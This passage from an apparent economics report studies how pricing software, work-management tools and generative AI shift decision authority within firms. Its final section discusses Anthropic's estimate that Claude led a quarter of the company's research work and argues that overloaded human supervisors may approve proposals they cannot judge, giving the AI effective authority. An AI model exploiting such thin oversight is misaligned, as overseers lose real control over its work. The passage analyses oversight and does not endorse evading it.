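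Managers often cut prices that the program recommended leaving alone. They had cut prices before the program arrived when stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they kept doing so. Their pay depended on revenue, so they had no obvious personal reason to want lower prices. But they could see unsold clothes more easily than lost revenue, and a sale can earn more if some stock is left over.

Zara's managers kept the right to override the program. In 2011 Zara began showing them how much revenue they were earning relative to the original value of their stock, which made no clear difference to how often they followed the program. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The rate at which franchises followed the program then rose about 9.5 percentage points more than in Zara's own shops. The managers who had followed it least changed the most, while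 those who had followed it most began to follow it a little less. Some of that pattern is probably regression to the mean. The study explains why managers departed from the program, but it doesn't test whether each departure lost money.

At Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default, and category managers can replace them with larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that blocked some of these discounts at random without telling the managers. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm couldn't observe, but they chose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm could set a different price in each.

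The first experiment covered only the managers' discounts that the company's forecasts ranked in the worse half. Blocking them for 15 days cut revenue by 60% but raised profit by 237%. The percentage gain in profit was so large partly because some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices. The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered the whole range, around 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every discount lowered revenue and had no clear effect on profit. Blocking only the half that the forecasts ranked better reduced profit, so the managers who set those discounts had known something useful.

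Randomization solves the selection problem here, but two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. If a manager cuts the price of boots to clear the warehouse, the decision may look like a mistake until the end of the season.

### Bank lending

In lending, the results depend on whether officers have useful information and a reason to use it well. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment on car loans, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had 6.8% lower default rates. The gap was widest for complicated loans and where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

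Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomized experiment in which lenders could use a slider to adjust a credit-scoring model's recommendation. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that late payment fell more and sales orders were bigger after the adjustments. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the lender that brought its loan officers back. They found that officers added more profit when they collected and used information that wasn't in the data, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. The study covers only loans the lender approved in 2024, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

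### Recent experiments on overruling AI

People who can see an AI recommendation usually follow it part of the way. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 South Korean employees either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation for their pension savings. The gap between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. So if one model recommended putting 80% into shares and another 40%, otherwise similar savers would end up about 15 percentage points apart. Two leading AI models gave substantially different advice when given identical information. Whoever picks the model therefore has some authority over the result, even where the saver is free to ignore the advice.

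People can become more likely to override software when an evaluator sees how often they follow it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with AI help and told them that an evaluator would decide who got further work. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, they switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they did so in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their judgment, and they were probably right. When Almog asked them to rate one another, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

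At Mrs. Fields, by contrast, headquarters could see the store figures, which gave cautious managers a reason to comply. The difference may lie in what the observer values. A firm that publishes override rates should expect them to change, though not necessarily for the better.

People may also take over too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer-service workers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, and they could step in at any time. A monitoring program also called them in when the AI couldn't solve a problem or the customer was getting angry.

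The AI made chats shorter but lowered customers' ratings for the chats it could handle. Workers preserved quality when they took over a technical problem, but did much worse with angry customers, sending them fewer messages and taking longer to offer solutions. They kept up their effort better when they stepped in on their own judgment, before the customer was fed up. Pay can't explain the difference between technical problems and angry customers, because all the chats that the AI could handle paid by volume, without the quality bonus that applied to other chats.

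The study randomized who supervised the AI, but not which chats needed a human to take over. Angry customers are harder to satisfy no matter who answers, so the poor results don't prove that the takeovers failed. The study also used a 2024 AI system, and a current one would probably fail less often and in different ways.

### What firms do after learning the result

A firm that finds it is losing money on overrides can restrict them. Huelden and colleagues suggest that Zalando could block the discounts its forecasts rank as bad and allow the rest, which worked on average in their experiments. But the ranking depends partly on the algorithm's own demand forecast, so it might block a manager's override when she has spotted a trend early and the override is most valuable. Whoever sets the cut-off would also gain authority over every category manager. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting the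 recruiters who make the most exceptions, though they warn that this could demoralize managers and shut out some who do know better.

Training people to question a recommendation may work better than pressing them to accept it. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically made more accurate and fairer decisions. Firms can also reward good overrides, for example by tying recruiters' pay to how their hires turn out. But Zara's managers already earned more when revenue rose, and they still followed their old rule until the screen showed them a figure they could interpret.

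Some firms do nothing when staff override the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer-electronics company whose staff were still overriding its stock program more than 80% of the time a year after it was installed. When a firm ignores overrides on this scale, real authority stays where it was before the firm bought the software.

Managers who want to keep the right to overrule software usually argue that they know things the model doesn't. The evidence supports this claim for new car parts and some of Zalando's discounts, but not for the recruiters in the job-test study. Even where managers are right, a firm can use their knowledge without giving them the final decision. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest letting buyers choose which products to carry and letting the algorithm divide the stock among stores.

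Letting buyers change the software's forecast would make use of what they hear from suppliers, but headquarters needs the buyers less once they have entered that information. A buyer who realizes this has a reason to keep her best tips to herself, as the divisional accountants at Golden Triangle did with their figures.

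## Work-management software and the number of managers

Work-management software gives a team a shared list of tasks, showing the person responsible, the deadline and the status of each, so everyone can see what their colleagues are doing and what is holding them up. The best-known example is Jira, which began as a tool for software developers. The programs that buyers and recruiters overrode made recommendations, such as which parts to stock or whom to hire, but work-management software usually leaves such decisions to its users.

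In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, Piyush Gulati, Arianna Marchetti and Phanish Puranam followed 3,017 listed American firms from 2010 to 2019. After a firm adopted work-management software, managers' share of its staff fell by about 3% compared with similar firms that hadn't adopted any. The firm's advertisements for non-managerial jobs also contained 5% to 7% more wording about working independently and with colleagues.

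### Two ways to need fewer managers

Gulati and colleagues assume that a firm employs enough managers to supply the supervision its staff need. Software can then reduce the number of managers by letting each one supervise more people or by letting workers sort out more problems without a manager.

Suppose 900 workers each need two hours of a manager's attention a week, and each manager can give 18 hours.

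| | Attention each worker needs | Attention each manager can give | Managers needed | Total supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 2 hours | 18 hours | 100 | 1,800 hours |
| Software that helps managers monitor | 2 hours | The equivalent of 22.5 hours | 80 | 1,800 hours |
| Software that helps workers coordinate | 1.6 hours | 18 hours | 80 | 1,440 hours |

The firm needs 20 fewer managers with either kind of software. With monitoring software, the remaining managers supervise everyone as closely as before, whereas coordination software lets workers settle a fifth of the problems that managers used to settle, so some authority has moved down to them. A count of managers can't distinguish the two cases, so the researchers also looked for signs of decentralization.

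Puranam and his co-authors now call the two kinds of technology vertical and lateral, and argue that firms can use AI in either way. According to Neely's summary in *Beyond automation* (2026), vertical tools give managers better monitoring and decision support, while lateral tools let colleagues share information and resolve dependencies among themselves. Both flatten the organization chart, but only lateral tools decentralize authority. Puranam and his co-authors call all such technology "OrgTech", a term that INSEAD's *OrgTech* (2026) applies to anything that changes how a firm coordinates work, allocates decisions or checks performance.

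The Mrs. Fields system was mostly vertical, since it helped a small headquarters supervise hundreds of stores.

The example assumes that a firm with spare managers will do without them. It could instead keep all 100 and have them supervise more closely. Monitoring software may therefore shift authority from workers to managers, who may step in more often when they can see more. In the American factories that relied on predictive analytics, manager payroll was lower and headquarters had taken over more of the decisions.

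### One task list, two uses

Work-management software can be lateral and vertical at once. Suppose a tester finds a fault in a company's payment page. Without a shared list, she tells her manager, who decides which programmer should fix it and what that person should put off. With a shared list, she enters the fault and assigns it to the programmer who wrote the page. He sees that it is blocking the launch and moves it to the top of his list without the manager having to decide anything.

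On Monday the manager opens the same list and sees that the programmer has had another task open for nine days. Before the software, he would have had to ask. The Singapore hospital's ERP system made work visible in the same way.

Gulati and colleagues class the tools as lateral partly because vendors advertise them as a way for colleagues to work together without much management. This is weak evidence, because vendors have little reason to advertise surveillance to the people who will use their product. The researchers also surveyed full-time employees who often use digital tools and interviewed staff at firms that had adopted work-management software. Both groups thought the tools mainly helped workers manage themselves. But the tools also include dashboards, time tracking and reports, and employees may not know how often their managers look at these.

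### How the researchers identified adopters

Firms don't publish lists of their software, so the researchers inferred which software they used from job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first year one of its advertisements listed Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen as a skill. These three products had about 40% of the market by revenue. The number of adopters counted this way rose from 106 in 2010 to 1,251 in 2019.

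Accounts of the study often cite software that its main measure doesn't track. Neely, for example, names Asana and Slack alongside Jira. The researchers tested chat programs such as Slack separately and found no clear effect on management.

Job advertisements seem to catch most adopters. They identified 93% of the firms that BuiltWith, a service that tracks the technology behind websites, recorded as using the tools. Searching the advertisements for all 14 products listed by the research firm Gartner added only 119 firms. The adoption dates are less certain, because a firm may use Jira for years before mentioning it to applicants. A single advertisement may reflect use by one team in a company of 10,000, but the results held when the researchers required two or four advertisements instead of one.

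They then compared 622 adopters with 941 non-adopters of similar size, age, profitability and number of business lines in the same broad industries, for up to four years before and after adoption. For example, if managers' share of staff fell from 26% to 24.5% at the adopters and from 26% to 25.3% at the others, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, 0.8 percentage points.

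This is a better design than the one-time comparison in the 2006 survey of plant managers. The two groups were on similar paths before adoption. Firms that adopted Tableau, a program for drawing charts, showed no comparable change, which suggests the results don't simply reflect a taste for new software. But a new chief executive who wants a flatter company may buy Jira and stop replacing managers in the same year, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those two decisions. The researchers say they can't be confident that the effect is causal.

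They also tried using adoption of the tools by a firm's peers as an instrument. This gave a fall of 6.2 percentage points, more than seven times the main estimate and enough to remove about a quarter of a typical firm's managers. An effect that large is hard to believe for work-management software. As with distance from Walldorf, the instrument may be picking up something else, such as an industry change that affects both the peers' software adoption and the firm's need for managers.

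### How large the changes were

The table gives the main results and, for scale, the average yearly change across all 3,017 firms.

| Measure | Average | Change after adoption | What that amounts to | Usual change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers as a share of staff | 25.2% | 0.81 points lower | 81 fewer managers per 10,000 staff | 0.31 points lower |
| Words about delegation per advertisement | 2.08 | 0.108 higher | One more word in every nine advertisements | 0.083 higher |
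| Skills in working with others per advertisement | 0.42 | 0.030 higher | One more skill in every 33 advertisements | 0.019 higher |

The fall in managers' share equals nearly three years of the general trend, and the changes in wording equal about a year and a half. The share of managers fell by about 0.1 points a year at firms without the tools, compared with 0.5 at firms that adopted them at some point.

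### Fewer managers, or more of everyone else

After adoption, the number of non-managers rose about 20% more than at comparable firms and the number of managers about 4% more, so managers' share of employees fell even though their number rose. Most adopters were probably growing without hiring managers at the same rate. Managers also left adopters more often, and advertisements for new managers listed slightly fewer skills, which the researchers take as a sign that firms relied on managers less.

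Growth could also explain some of the pattern. A firm that is hiring quickly has good reason to buy coordination software and may take a year or two to appoint the managers it needs. The researchers controlled for firm size, but this delay could still look like an effect of the software.

Managers are also hard to count. The researchers used job titles from more than 20 million online career profiles. The data company Revelio Labs sorts these titles into four levels of seniority, and the researchers counted the top two as managers. This definition leaves out first-line supervisors but still classes a quarter of the average firm's staff as managers, some of whom are presumably senior specialists who supervise nobody. Including first-line supervisors doubled the estimated fall, to 1.7 points. This supports the researchers' explanation, since a team that sorts out its own tasks mainly reduces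 the work of its immediate supervisor.

For the main result, the researchers took the number of managers from the profiles and the total number of staff from company accounts. In another check, they took both from the profiles, and the fall in managers' share shrank to 0.2 points and could more easily have been chance. Suppose an adopter buys a business with 2,000 warehouse staff, few of whom have an online profile. All of the new staff would appear in the accounts at once, but only a few would appear in the profiles, so managers' share would fall much further in the main measure than in the check. Managers' share fell in every version, but the size of the fall depends heavily on how the researchers counted.

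### Can a job advertisement show who decides?

The researchers measured delegation by starting with terms such as "autonomy", "take initiative" and "minimal supervision", then using a language model trained on 50,000 advertisements to find words that employers use in similar ways. They measured cooperation among colleagues by counting skills such as teamwork, communication, negotiation and presentation.

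But a call centre that asks for people who can work with minimal supervision may only mean that nobody will be free to help them. And salespeople negotiate with customers and present to them no matter who sets the prices.

Both the adoption date and the measure of decentralization come from job advertisements, so a change in how a firm writes them could affect both. Suppose a firm replaces three-line notices with full descriptions in 2014. Its advertisements then mention Jira, "teamwork" and "initiative" for the first time, even though the work has not changed. The wording about delegation rose mostly in the year of adoption and then levelled off, as it would if firms had switched to a new template. The researchers instead suggest that it levelled off because firms stop mentioning independence once it has become normal.

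They still found the increases after excluding every advertisement that mentioned the tools, and after excluding computing jobs, which adopters advertised in larger numbers. Controlling for the number of advertisements, the number of skills in each, and other changes such as a move to cloud computing cut the increase in delegation words by a fifth and the increase in cooperation skills by more than two-fifths. They also got similar results from employee reviews on Glassdoor and from O\*NET, an American government database of occupations.

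This is reasonable evidence that adopters began to look for more independent staff, but it doesn't show which decisions those staff could make. The shared list in the payment-page example moved authority over who does what next, which is all the researchers' explanation requires. A programmer who chooses the order of his own tasks may still have no say over the budget, the deadline or whether to build the page. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't establish whether workers had more autonomy.

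### Why intranets seemed to do the opposite

Plant managers in the 2006 survey had less autonomy in firms with an intranet. This seems to conflict with these results, because an intranet also helps people work together, but Gulati and colleagues class the intranet as a technology that strengthens managers' supervision. They think ERP more likely lightened managers' load. They classified both technologies after the results were known, so the 2006 findings don't test their theory. They had independent grounds for how they classified work-management tools.

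The technologies probably do differ, perhaps in whom they make it easier to ask. An intranet makes it easier to refer a problem upwards, as in Garicano's model, while a shared task list also lets people ask a colleague. But an intranet connects colleagues too, and plant managers who had one still had less autonomy. People may need more than a connection to go to a colleague instead of a manager. The tester in the example can bypass her manager because the list shows who is responsible for the page and what he is working on, which a message service wouldn't. The lack of a clear effect from chat programs fits this explanation.

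Gulati and colleagues cite an older study that also linked communication technology with more hierarchy. Maria Guadalupe and Julie Wulf found in 2010 that firms had more levels of management in industries that invested more in this technology, but they had no investment figures for individual firms.

The timing could matter too. Intranets were far from universal in 2006. By the 2010s most large American firms presumably had fast networks, so the later study measures the effect of adding a shared task list to a firm whose staff could already reach one another easily. Neither study can show whether a task list would have had the same effect in 2006.

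Differences in what the studies measured explain at least as much. The 2006 survey covered plant managers' large decisions, while the job advertisements concern how non-managers do their daily work. Gulati and colleagues describe the intranet finding as a loss of autonomy for workers, but the clear result was for plant managers.

The 2006 survey also differed in covering only manufacturers. In Gulati and colleagues' data, manufacturers asked for more cooperation in their advertisements after adoption, but the change in delegation was close to zero. Nearly all of the increase in delegation came from other industries, particularly services such as software and finance. The two studies therefore hardly disagree about factories. A plant manager may need headquarters' approval over the network to buy a $20,000 machine while the plant's engineers rearrange their own tasks in Jira.

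## Generative AI and company hierarchies: models and measurements

Generative AI produces text, code or images in response to ordinary language, so unlike work-management software, it can do the work itself and propose the answer. Economists' models of how this might change company hierarchies disagree, mainly because they assume different things about whether anyone checks the AI, whether it can work alone, and whether managers want the same things as their bosses. Researchers have begun to measure changes in jobs, skills and contact between colleagues, but these studies don't record who decided a given kind of question before a firm adopted AI and who decides it now.

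### A machine that takes the easiest problems

The simplest prediction predates generative AI. In the 2009 version of their study of ERP and intranets, Bloom and colleagues added a machine to Garicano's model, in which juniors solve common problems and pass rare ones up to seniors. The machine handles the most common problems. As it improves, juniors handle a smaller share of problems and the seniors' share stays the same.

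The plant manager in the earlier example settled 75% of problems, those up to 0.5 on the scale, and referred the other 25% to headquarters. Suppose a machine takes over everything up to 0.3, which covers 51% of problems. The manager now settles 24%, and headquarters still settles 25%. She has no reason to learn more, because going from 0.5 to 0.6 would take as much effort as before and save as many referrals. Headquarters' share of the problems that people settle rises from a quarter to about half, though it has taken over none of hers. If the machine reached 0.6, she would have nothing left to settle, and headquarters would settle only 16% of all problems.

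The key assumption is that the machine's answers are correct, so nobody spends time checking them. That is reasonable for Bloom and colleagues' example, a machine that sorts cheques, but not for generative AI.

They also predicted that the span of control would stay the same, because each junior would send up as many questions as before. But if the machine saves juniors time, the firm may need fewer of them for the same work. The seniors would still have as many questions to answer, so each would supervise fewer juniors.

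### AI answers that somebody has to check

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm whose AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, so the firm has a person check everything the AI does. Only someone who could have solved the problem can check the answer. The firm also employs only as many juniors as it needs.

Suppose that problems are spread evenly from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard), and that the AI does the juniors' tasks up to *r*. Let *v* be the time it takes to check an answer, *q* the time it takes to redo a wrong one, and *h* the share that are wrong, with a junior's time on one ordinary task equal to 1. The junior time needed per problem is then

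*L* = 1 − *r* + (*v* + *h·q*)·*r*

Suppose checking an AI's answer takes 0.4 of the usual time per task, redoing a wrong one takes 0.8, and one answer in ten is wrong. An AI that does the easiest 35% of tasks then cuts junior time to 0.82 of its previous level. Juniors save less than 35% because they spend time checking answers and redoing the wrong ones.

The firm then decides how much its juniors should know. More knowledgeable juniors cost more but ask the senior experts less often. Because the firm now pays for fewer juniors, it can afford more knowledgeable ones, and they must know at least as much as the AI to check it. The table shows a firm with 1,000 problems to solve. All values except the error rate are the ones Xu and colleagues use to illustrate this case.

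| | Juniors | How far up the scale they must know | Problems that reach an expert | Experts | Juniors per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 0.41 | 59% | 297 | 3.37 |
| AI does the easiest 35% | 818 | 0.50 | 50% | 252 | 3.25 |
| AI does the easiest 80% | 584 | 0.80 | 20% | 100 | 5.84 |

The span of control first narrows, because the firm sheds juniors faster than experts, and then widens, because the remaining juniors know so much that they rarely need help. The narrowing here is less than 4%, which would be hard to detect in a real firm. With other parameter values, a very capable and reliable AI removes the hierarchy, leaving a single layer of people who can solve every problem.

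When the AI does 80% of the tasks in this example, the juniors know exactly as much as it does. They decide for themselves only whether to accept its answers, and they ask an expert about everything else. Authority still seems to move down, because far fewer problems reach an expert.

Firms can also use AI in three other ways, which Xu and colleagues expect to have the opposite effect on what juniors need to know:

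| What the AI does | Knowledge the firm wants in juniors | Share of problems that reach an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out juniors' easier tasks | More | Falls |
| Helps juniors with problems beyond their own knowledge | Less | Rises |
| Answers juniors' questions in place of an expert | Less | Rises |
| Helps experts answer questions faster | Less | Rises |

A junior who uses AI to solve a problem she doesn't understand can't tell whether the answer is right, so an expert has to check it. Every problem beyond her own knowledge still reaches an expert, for help or for checking, and there are more of these problems because the firm now hires juniors who know less. An assistant that seems to give juniors more independence can therefore give experts a say in more of the juniors' work. The span of control narrows and later widens in these cases too.

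All of this depends on the firm checking every answer. If the firm stops checking, or if its checkers approve whatever they see, it saves the time spent checking, but the AI's answer becomes the decision. Xu and colleagues also assume in their main model that a more capable AI is no more reliable, though they report similar results when errors fall as capability rises.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

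*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a whole economy instead of one firm. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help workers when they get stuck. Firms can turn computing power into AI agents that all know the same amount. The key assumption is that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce.

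The results depend on whether the AI can work alone and how much it knows:

| Kind of AI | What happens to people's jobs | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as a worker | Some workers become solvers | The most knowledgeable |
| Works alone, knows as much as a solver | Some solvers go back to routine work | The least and the most knowledgeable |
| Only gives advice | The least knowledgeable ask the AI instead of a person | The least knowledgeable |

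Total output is higher when the AI can work alone, because an AI that only advises leaves some of the computing power idle.

AI agents that work alone also change whom the best people supervise. If answering a question takes half as long as attempting a problem, a solver can support 1/(0.5·(1 − *z*)) workers who each solve a share *z* of their problems unaided. That is about 3.5 AI agents that solve 42.5% of problems, or 13 that solve 85%. When AI is only as capable as a worker, the best solvers move to supervising AI agents, which are less capable than the people those solvers used to help. Their spans, the number of workers or agents each supports, therefore shrink. Weaker solvers each support more people, and the remaining human workers get worse advice. A company's average span could therefore stay the same while individual managers' spans moved in opposite directions.

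Ide and Talamàs mention some anecdotal support. Research on investment banks found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI took over tasks the analysts used to do. In a 2022 survey, merger lawyers reported that AI had taken over routine work such as document review, which freed junior lawyers for harder work.

The AI in this model either solves a problem or passes it on. It never gives a wrong answer that looks right, so nobody has to check its work. The main results assume that some people know more than the AI does, which was safer to assume in 2023 than it is now. In an extension where the AI can solve everything, the most knowledgeable people are worse off after it arrives.

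### Automation when the manager has other aims

The models so far leave out conflicts of interest within the firm. In *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority*, Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2019) build their model on such a conflict and conclude that more automation leads firms to centralize.

Their example is a carmaker that must decide how far to favour electric cars over petrol cars, for instance in its research budget. The manager of the electric division knows how strong demand will be, but he cares more about his own division. The chief executive cares about both divisions equally but has to guess the demand. As in the pump-factory example, the firm has to choose between a better-informed manager and an impartial chief executive.

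The key assumption is that an automated task produces the same output however well the decision suits its division. Automation therefore reduces the loss from a poor decision. A firm that decides centrally automates the electric division, where the chief executive knows least. A firm that delegates automates the petrol division, to protect it from the bias of the other division's manager.

Suppose the electric division's manager values a dollar of the petrol division's profit at 35 cents. Solving the model gives these expected losses, measured as fractions of the difference between a good and a bad result in one division without automation:

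| | Loss if the chief executive decides | Loss if the manager decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.208 | 0.205 | The manager |
| Automation equal to half of one division's tasks | 0.125 | 0.128 | The chief executive |

Automation reduces both losses, but it reduces the loss from ignorance more than the loss from bias. The example is deliberately close to the tipping point. Without automation, the firm delegates if the manager values a dollar to the other division at more than 33 cents. Automation raises that threshold to 40 cents, so the manager loses the decision even though the firm has automated only the tasks below him.

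The assumption that automated tasks are insensitive to the decision fits a welding robot better than generative AI. A robot welds an unpopular car as well as a popular one, but an AI system that answers customers' questions about electric cars will get little use if nobody wants the cars. The model still works if automated tasks are less sensitive to the decision than human ones, but nobody has shown that this holds for office work done by AI.

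Dogan and colleagues also expect firms with more automation to rely less on bonuses that align managers' interests with the firm's. In the American factories that used predictive analytics, authority moved up, as the model would predict, but performance pay grew stronger. Predictive analytics produces forecasts rather than automating tasks, so the factory evidence doesn't test the model directly.

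### A trial of an AI assistant in 42 teams

The best-designed measurement of how generative AI affects working relationships is a randomized trial at a European technology services firm. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which covered 316 employees in 42 teams. Some received an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and was customized with the company's own knowledge, and the rest worked as usual. Employees with the assistant could ask it about, for example, a customer's history or a product's specifications.

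After three months, employees with the assistant worked with more colleagues and exchanged knowledge with more of them. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, which summarizes the trial, gives the average changes:

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional colleagues the employee worked with | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Additional colleagues the employee exchanged knowledge with | 5.2 | 0.8 |

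People with the assistant did not consult their colleagues less. Büchsenschuss and colleagues suggest that it freed time for working together and made each person more useful to consult. Technical specialists became more central in the exchange of knowledge. The sales staff, whose work was broader, gained most in output, each taking on about 3.6 more projects, an increase roughly 2.5 projects larger than the specialists'.

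Randomization makes it likely that the assistant caused these changes. But employees who know they are trying a new tool may remember more conversations, and the firm's leaders had endorsed the assistant and trained people to use it. Three months is too short to show whether the extra contacts last. The increase in projects could explain some of the extra contact, since each new project brings new people to talk to.

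The trial suggests that a company assistant can help colleagues deal with one another directly, but it doesn't show that authority moved. A salesperson who consults three more engineers before making an offer may still need the same manager to approve the discount.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it, so a company might decide it needs fewer teams. This is compatible with the result from the technology firm, despite the apparent conflict, because Procter & Gamble's staff were told whether to work with a colleague, while the technology firm's employees chose whom to contact and had more projects to discuss. If a firm did replace pairs with individuals, some colleagues would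 lose their say in proposals, even if the proposals were just as good.

### Fewer juniors, or fewer managers?

Studies of employment and job advertisements cover many more firms, but they are less direct evidence of who makes decisions. Their findings also conflict on which part of the hierarchy is shrinking.

Xu and colleagues cite two large studies of junior workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and others found in 2025 that employment of early-career workers had fallen by about 13% since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of senior workers was stable or rising. The declines were concentrated where firms used AI to automate tasks and were much smaller where AI assisted people. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring fewer people, and kept about the same number of seniors. For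 example, if a firm with 100 juniors and 25 seniors loses 10 juniors, it goes from 4 juniors per senior to 3.6.

*Skill Deprioritization* found signs of the opposite in job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies, covering a year before and a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers sorted skills by the kind of organizing work they involve, then compared companies in industries whose jobs are highly exposed to AI with companies in less exposed industries.

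| Organizing skill | Change in advertisements at exposed companies, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Dividing up and scheduling work | 23% fewer |
| Monitoring performance | 23% fewer |
| Coordinating people | 21% fewer |
| Communicating in writing | 21% fewer |
| Communicating in person | 18% fewer |
| Dealing with unexpected operational problems | 19% fewer |
| Choosing and assigning staff | No clear change |
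| Designing incentives | No clear change |
| Resolving conflicts | No clear change |

Exposed companies also advertised fewer managerial jobs relative to other jobs. This is what one would expect if AI let each manager supervise more people, as it does in the paper's model. Managers in the model deal with a queue of problems. If AI makes the time each problem takes more predictable, the queue gets shorter, and the manager can take on more staff without making anyone wait longer.

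But the timing suggests that reorganization wasn't the cause. Advertisements asking for skill in dividing up work fell by 23% in the first three months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have rearranged their work around it. The researchers interpret the early falls as reflecting what firms expected AI to do. Exposed industries may also have cut hiring for other reasons, such as rising interest rates. The falls in demand for skills in coordination and dividing up work held after the researchers controlled for the total number of advertisements, and most results held when they excluded technology and professional-services companies. Tests with false release dates nine and twelve months earlier found no effect. These checks make a general hiring slump a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out another shock to managerial hiring in exposed industries at the end of 2022.

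The comparison also relies on each company's industry, so it doesn't show whether the company itself used AI. A job advertisement that no longer mentions performance reviews doesn't show who now does them. The company may have handed them to software or a more senior manager, or stopped doing them.

The studies could all be right, because a senior employee isn't necessarily a manager. A software firm that stopped hiring junior programmers and team leaders but kept its experienced programmers would have fewer juniors per senior and more staff per manager. Ide and Talamàs cite another study of job advertisements, by Berger and others, which found fewer openings for entry-level office jobs and more for executives after ChatGPT's release. Executives are a small part of management, so this finding is also compatible with a decline in middle managers.

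### Cutting layers and giving reasons

Companies have been removing managers. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41% of employees said their company had cut layers of management. The figure is based on employees' impressions and doesn't show how many layers were cut, whether AI contributed, or who took over the managers' decisions.

Amazon's stated reasons for cutting management layers and office jobs have varied. In September 2024, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that each large division should raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He complained that too many managers reviewed each topic before it could move forward, and he didn't give AI as a reason. When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, its head of human resources mentioned both AI and wanting fewer layers. A few days later, Jassy told investors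 that AI wasn't really behind the cuts, at least not yet, and that the main reason was the company's culture.

A company can also have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. Investors may like to hear that AI has made managers unnecessary, and employees may accept that explanation more easily than being told that the company hired too many people. Pinsonneault and Kraemer had the same difficulty separating computers from other causes of the 1980s job cuts.

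Jassy's complaint was at least about decision authority. If a proposal used to need five reviews and now needs two, the people who wrote it have probably gained some control. But a company can meet a target for its ratio of managers without changing any approvals, for example by moving some managers into jobs with no direct reports while still requiring their sign-off. To show that authority had shifted, Amazon would have to publish figures such as the number of sign-offs a proposal needs, or the amount a team may spend without asking, before and after the change. Companies rarely disclose these.

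Managers may also influence whether their staff use AI. Gallup, the polling company, found in 2025 that employees used AI more often when their manager actively supported it. The link may not be causal, since managers who like AI may have teams whose work suits it. If it is causal, a company that cuts managers to save money because of AI could slow its own adoption of the technology. Managers could also keep AI out of work they would rather keep, much as the accountants at Golden Triangle kept their own product-profit system.

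### What it means for an AI to lead the work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Whether this is a shift in authority depends on which steps the AI took over. Suppose a researcher asks a model to find out why a program keeps failing. The model proposes possible causes, chooses which tests to run, interprets the results and writes a repair, which the researcher approves. It is fair to say the model led the work, but the researcher chose the problem, can reject the repair and answers for the result. The researcher has delegated the choice of method and kept control of the aim, as a manager does when giving a capable employee a task and reviewing the outcome. If the model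 also chose which problem to investigate and how much computing power to spend on it, it would be making decisions that normally belong to a research manager.

Supervision also varies in how much it limits the AI's authority, because the AI has real authority whenever the supervisor doesn't know enough to overrule it. Suppose Claude always has a proposal. With the same 26%, Claude has real authority over about 2.6% of the company's research work if supervisors look closely enough to judge nine proposals in ten, and about 21% if they can judge only one in five.

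The difference matters because Claude's share grew more than 25-fold in six months, giving supervisors far more of its work to review. They may have had time, since they were presumably leading less of the work themselves. But reviewing someone else's research can be harder than doing one's own, and an overloaded supervisor may end up approving whatever arrives. Anthropic's estimate would be more useful if it included how often supervisors changed or rejected Claude's proposals, and how often those decisions turned out to be right.

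Anthropic is also an unusual company. Its staff build the model they use, and much of their work is code and experiments that a computer can run, so an AI system can test its own ideas. The 26% share there is weak evidence about how much an AI leads at an insurer or a hospital.

### How the models stand up so far

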